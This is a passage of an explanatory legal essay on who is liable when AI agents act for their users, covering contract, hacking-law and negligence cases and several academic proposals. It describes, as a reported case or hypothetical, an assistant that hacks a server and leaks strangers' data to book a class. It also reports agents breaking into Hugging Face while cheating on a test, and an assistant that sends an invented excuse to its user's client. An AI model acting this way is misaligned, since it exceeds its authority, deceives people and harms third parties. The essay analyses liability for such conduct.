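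The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 that addresses surprises of this kind. It is a template, so it has legal force only where a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system to take them. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. A hotel can hardly hold a lone traveller to her assistant's booking of 400 rooms, though it can probably hold her to a booking of one room at a high but ordinary price.

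In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld cryptocurrency trades that a program had made at 250 times the market rate after a technical fault. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* explains that the court looked at what the programmer had intended, which made sense because the program always followed its code. No programmer chose a language model's response to each situation, so a court would probably have to ask instead what the user or the deployer knew when they set the assistant to work.

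### Whether Mara's waiver binds her

In the United States, the waiver probably binds Mara. Passengers on a cancelled flight can generally get their money back unless they accept an alternative, and Mara's assistant accepted one. She had chosen the assistant to deal with the airline, it showed her accurate terms, and she tapped "approve". Courts usually hold people to terms they had a fair chance to read, even if they didn't. The airline also had no reason to suspect that she hadn't read these.

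The rule on mistakes wouldn't help her. She made her mistake while using her own assistant, not while dealing with the airline's program, and the approval screen gave her a chance to avoid it.

If the assistant had accepted the voucher without showing her the offer, she would have a better argument. A human agent might have lacked authority to give up her refund, because her instruction didn't clearly cover that. But the airline could reply that she had put the program forward to settle the matter and that many passengers choose vouchers. The airline would probably still win under rules that treat software as its user's instrument. It would be much less likely to win if it had hidden the waiver, or if its own system could detect that the assistant had misread the offer.

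Consumer law may give Mara more protection in Europe. Under the EU's 2004 regulation on air passengers, an airline may refund a passenger in vouchers only with the passenger's signed agreement. In *Cobult v TAP Air Portugal* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that a passenger can give this agreement by completing an online form, provided the airline has first given her the clear and full information she needs to make an informed choice. The case concerned a form on an airline's website, and the court did not decide whether information reaches a passenger if only her software has read it. Mara's assistant did pass the terms on, so the airline could argue that she had the information she needed. If it had not, she would have a good argument that she never made an informed choice.

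The more expensive ticket almost certainly binds Mara too. The airline sold it at the listed price and could not know how much she wanted to spend. An American rule lets passengers cancel a booking for free within 24 hours, but only if they book at least a week before departure. If Mara boards the flight knowing what it cost, she will find it very hard to argue that she never accepted the purchase.

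### Who enters a customer's account

An assistant can also break a contract its user made years earlier by accepting a website's terms of service. In the leading case on assistants in customers' accounts, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose assistant can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, a federal judge in California temporarily barred Comet's assistant from Amazon in March 2026. The judge thought it had probably broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

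On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the ban because it concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the judges reached this conclusion because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The user's own browser communicates with Amazon, while the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next.

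*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's view that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. They applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused.

The court ruled only on whether Amazon was entitled to a temporary ban. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks what this means for those users, since Amazon may have claims against them if they are the ones who enter its site. He also expects courts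 to examine what suppliers do to help, and to treat a supplier as the one who acts if it does too much, though nobody yet knows how much that is.

Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" and asked the full Ninth Circuit to restore the ban (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. By 1 December, a judge had narrowed that complaint but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The appeals court relied on how Comet's traffic reached Amazon, so the result might differ for a version that sent its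 traffic through Perplexity's own servers.

Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse in September after Meta declined to remove Amazon's shop from it. Muse's users began to see a notice saying that such access violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

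The TechRadar reviewer who gave Muse his Amazon login to buy shorts might therefore break his own contract with Amazon if he did so again. Amazon would be more likely to close his account than to sue him, since it would struggle to show that one pair of shorts had cost it anything. But losing an account with years of purchases in it could be a serious penalty.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask whether the platform or the user should decide if software may use an account on the user's behalf. If the platform decides, it can exclude an assistant after the user and the supplier have spent time and money adapting to the site, and that risk will lead them to invest too little. If the user decides, the supplier may take too little care, because other people bear some of the harm from leaked data or overloaded servers. Zhang and Xu prefer certification, under which a platform would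 have to admit any assistant that met standards for security, record-keeping and the user's authorisation, but could refuse the rest.

They support this with an economic model and simulations that they call illustrative, so the case for certification rests on their assumptions about costs and incentives. Much would depend on who wrote the standards. If Amazon did, it could make them too expensive for its rivals to meet. Assistants' suppliers would be tempted to make them cheap to meet.

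### What a claimant has to prove

Someone who claims negligence has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia applied this test to a chatbot's answer. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The tribunal held that Air Canada owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and that it had failed to do so. The airline had to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

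Air Canada's defence, as the tribunal understood it, was that the law should treat the chatbot as distinct from the airline and hold it liable for what it told customers. The Business Times reports that the tribunal found this argument "remarkable". The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case was fairly easy because the airline's chatbot had misled the airline's own customer. Negligence is harder to prove if the claimant is a stranger to the defendant. Many courts are also reluctant to make people pay for purely financial losses unless the two sides had a closer relationship.

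California has barred a similar defence. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability just by showing that the system acted autonomously. But the law doesn't create a new right to compensation. A claimant still has to prove the rest of her case, and the defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault. Nobody can sue under the AI Agent Accountability Act, a US Senate proposal announced on 1 October 2026, unless Congress enacts it.

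Under the EU's product liability rules, a claimant has to show that a product was defective, that the defect caused her harm, and that the law covers this kind of harm. She does not have to prove carelessness. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software as a product, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

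The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and the loss of data that people don't use for work, so it would help a user whose assistant destroyed ten years of family photographs. It wouldn't help Mara recover $400, because it doesn't cover a purely financial loss such as a bad deal.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The claimant has to prove that an employee committed a wrong and that it was closely enough connected with the job. The doctrine doesn't easily extend to software, which has no legal duties to breach.

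The company that supplies the software can owe such duties, as *Mobley v. Workday* illustrates. Derek Mobley says that Workday's hiring software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let him pursue the claim that Workday was an "agent" of the employers who used it, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it. Here "agent" means the company, not its software. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone. The claim depends on anti-discrimination statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, so it offers limited help to someone complaining about a bad purchase.

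Contracts between companies can decide which of them finally bears a loss. A developer's terms may make a business customer solely responsible for what it does with the model. A deployer that accepts such terms may have to pay Mara and be unable to recover the money from the developer. But The Business Times points out that contracts bind only the people who sign them, so such a clause doesn't stop Mara's client from suing the developer. The EU's directive also forbids companies from using contracts to exclude their liability to people their defective products injure.

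### What Mara could recover

Mara's best claim is probably against the deployer, with which she has a contract. If the deployer advertised that the assistant would ask before spending money, she can argue that the assistant did not work as promised. If she had switched on a setting that allowed purchases without approval, her claim would be much weaker.

She has also lost less than $400, because the assistant got her a $400 voucher in place of the cash. If the voucher is worth $300 to her, she has lost $100. If she could sue for negligence and a court found her 60% at fault for not reading the screen, she would receive $40 in a place that divides damages by fault.

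The same reasoning applies to the flight. If the assistant spent $300 more than her original fare, and the cheapest flight that would have got her to the meeting cost $180 more, the assistant's choice cost her $120, because she would have had to pay the other $180 anyway.

Few people would sue over these amounts. But if 10,000 users each lost $100, the total would be $1 million, enough to interest a regulator or a lawyer who brings group claims. A deployer that expects only individual complaints has much less reason to fix the problem.

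Mara's client has almost no claim over the invented illness, because he would need to show that the lie caused him a loss. If he spent $200 moving the meeting, he would have spent the same had he been told about the cancelled flight. He would have a stronger case if the assistant had falsely told him that Mara was bringing a signed contract and he had hired staff as a result. He could then argue that she was careless to let software write to him unsupervised, and that the deployer was careless to make this the default.

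### An errand that became a break-in

A discussion paper from Singapore, published in May 2026, includes a case in which an assistant harms people other than its user. As The Business Times recounts it, a user tells her assistant to sign her up for a class at midnight. The assistant can't reach her data because the server is down for maintenance, so it hacks the server and leaks other people's personal information. Its reasoning log identifies this as a serious step that it would normally ask her about first, but it goes ahead because she is asleep and the class might fill up.

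The people whose data leaked would struggle to prove negligence, partly because the model's developer had no relationship with them or with the company whose server the assistant attacked. They would also have to show whether the harm came from the user's instruction, a gap in the deployer's safety rules or the model's training. Most of the evidence would be in the companies' logs and code.

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how OpenAI's agents broke into the open-source platform Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a security test. After that, a developer can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent breaking into a computer to finish a task, because the law usually requires only that a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm.

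Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose that the law attribute an assistant's acts to a person or company without making the assistant a legal person. In the Singapore case, this would prevent everyone involved from calling the break-in nobody's act. It would also avoid giving victims the right to sue a program that owns nothing. But the principle doesn't determine whose act the break-in was. If the law always chose the user, a woman who wanted to join a class could owe damages to thousands of strangers for something that happened while she slept. If it chose the deployer or the developer, it would need a further reason to pick one over the other.

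Yao proposes choosing which legal rules apply based on how the user and the software interacted before the harm. If the user controlled each step, the software was a tool and the ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply. If the user and the software shared the planning, courts should borrow rules from similar relationships between people. A user who sets a goal and leaves the method to the software resembles someone who hires an independent contractor, and a user who acts on the software's advice resembles a client who relies on a professional. Yao cites *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The court found that they had abandoned their duty to check.

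Yao uses the term "autonomous drift" for cases where the software changes its own goals or takes new steps without checking with the user. Yao compares this to an employee who leaves his route to run a personal errand, for which his employer is usually not liable. Strict product liability would also apply to drift. One episode can pass through several of these stages. The class booking began with a goal the user set and drifted when the assistant decided to attack the server. The log would show when this happened, so the user would probably escape liability and the victims would seek compensation from the companies behind the product.

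The test works well in this case because nobody would think that booking a class includes hacking. The strongest objection is that it works worst when an instruction is vague, which is when people most need it. Yao accepts that the wording of Heyneman's request could support either side, and suggests asking whether the software ever presented the sponsorship to him as part of the plan. It did not, but people delegate because they don't want to see every part of the plan. Mara did not see the later flight before the assistant bought it either, and few people would say that the purchase departed from "sort it out". A court would still have to decide which unseen steps she had implicitly allowed.

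Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, all at Harvard, draw on medieval English animal law to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can be held responsible for them. According to Harvard Magazine, they compare a city's advice chatbot to a Pomeranian, whose owner must correct its mistakes and compensate anyone it harms. Software that controls a car is more like a pit bull, which also has an owner but needs closer regulation. Freely copied, low-risk models are like foxes, which people mostly tolerate. Dangerous systems that nobody controls are like wolves, and regulators should keep them away from anything they could damage.

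Weinstock wants such systems to carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owner and permissions. The tags would help the company whose server the assistant attacked find out whom to contact. They would also address Amazon's complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself. If no one can trace the harm back to a person, he suggests treating the software somewhat like a corporation and compensating victims from an insurance pool or a government fund.

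The analogy's main weakness is that an assistant has no breed by which to judge its danger. The class-booking assistant would have seemed harmless until it hacked the server, so a regulator who classified it by its purpose would have given it light rules. A dog, like the golem, also usually has only one person responsible for it. The common law traditionally made a dog's owner strictly liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that it was dangerous. If courts applied this rule to each software model separately, strict liability might not cover the first break-in by each new release.

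Lawmakers could avoid many of these disputes by making the deployer or developer pay regardless of fault. The Business Times objects that companies would then have no reason to test their products, because a careful company would face the same liability as a careless one. But a careful company would have fewer accidents to pay for. Suppose $1 million of testing reduces a deployer's serious accidents from ten a year to two, and each accident costs $500,000 in compensation. The testing would save the company $4 million a year in compensation. The objection is stronger if companies pay into an insurance pool at a flat rate, since testing would then save them very little. A pool could restore the incentive by charging more to companies whose assistants cause more harm.
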